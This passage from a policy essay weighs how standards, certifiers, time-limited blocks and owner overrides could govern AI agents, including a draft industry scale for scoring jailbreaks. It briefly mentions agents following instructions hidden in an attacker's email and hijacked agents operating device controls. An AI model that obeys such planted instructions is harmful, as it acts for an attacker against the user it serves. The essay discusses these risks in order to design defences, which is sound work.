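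"Sandboxing isn't bargaining," Nottingham writes, because a sandbox only enforces the permissions the user has granted. If every mail assistant requires access to the whole inbox and users tire of refusing, the sandbox will enforce terms that are bad for them. Nottingham wants agents to use standard tools with suitable limits built in. A standard mail tool, for example, might let any agent draft a message but require the user's confirmation before it goes to a new address. No assistant could then require users to allow unlimited sending.

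Browsers are a less encouraging precedent than this suggests. Nottingham concedes that browser makers have fought over copy protection and tracking, and that Google retained data from Chrome's private browsing mode. Google earns most of its money from advertising and makes the most widely used browser, so it has unusual influence over the bargain. Open meetings do not help users much if one company can ignore the result.

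Agents are also harder to standardize. Websites request access to a fairly short list of things on a computer, such as the camera or the user's location, while people give agents new kinds of work every day. Limits that seem sensible in 2026 could block useful work in 2028. Nottingham acknowledges this risk but thinks unlimited flexibility has a drawback too, because most people cannot tell what an unconstrained agent is doing.

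An agent can still follow instructions in an attacker's email even if its maker has accepted every term of a standard. Nottingham is right that a sandbox cannot supply fair terms, but an agent standard would need a sandbox to hold a hijacked agent to those terms. The standard would also have to leave room for home-built agents. Anyone may write a browser without a license, an advantage that agents would lose if the standard admitted only certified products.

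### What the remedies would cost in security

Public standards would show a rejected developer what to fix and let outsiders check whether a platform provider's own agent meets the same requirements. They would also help attackers study the defenses, though certifiers could reduce this risk by publishing the requirements and keeping the test attacks secret. A standards committee may need months to respond to an attack that spreads in a day, so someone would need the power to tighten rules temporarily.

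After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. With an agreed scale, both sides could have argued over something definite in June. But some of the companies drafting the scale make the models it would be used to assess, so outside researchers should help set the thresholds.

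Having several certifiers would prevent one company from shutting out a product, but a developer could also submit an unsafe agent to each one until it passed. If the agent had a 10% chance of passing each of three independent certifiers, it would have a 27% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9³). Certifiers could share their rejections and retest products at random, but someone would still need the power to remove a careless certifier. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites' identities, and issued a false certificate for Google. Browsers accepted it until their makers stopped trusting DigiNotar.

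Appeals weaken security if harmful software stays available until they are decided. Blocking first and reviewing quickly is safer, provided that the block expires unless an independent body confirms it. Fourteen days might be enough for most cases, with an extension if the danger continues. Apple decided the Eyes Up appeal itself, under a rule vague enough to cover almost anything unpleasant. An outside reviewer could have asked how Eyes Up, an archive without live locations, endangered officers. The same time limit could apply to government orders, with a judge examining any secret evidence. A block that expires too early might make dangerous software available again, but officials have less reason to produce their evidence if an order has no deadline.

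A guaranteed owner override would do the most harm where scammers coach their victims or a hijacked agent can operate the controls. A delay and a physical confirmation that software cannot imitate would reduce both risks, and allowing exceptions for single apps would limit the damage from a mistake. As in the older dispute over attestation, the override need not let owners deceive a bank about what their device is running.

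Another drawback of the guarantee is that it would limit Google's power to change the advanced flow remotely. That power threatens user autonomy, but it would also let Google respond quickly if criminals learned to automate the process. A law could allow Google to suspend the override for a few weeks in such an emergency and require it to publish the reason. The override would then return automatically unless an independent reviewer agreed to an extension.
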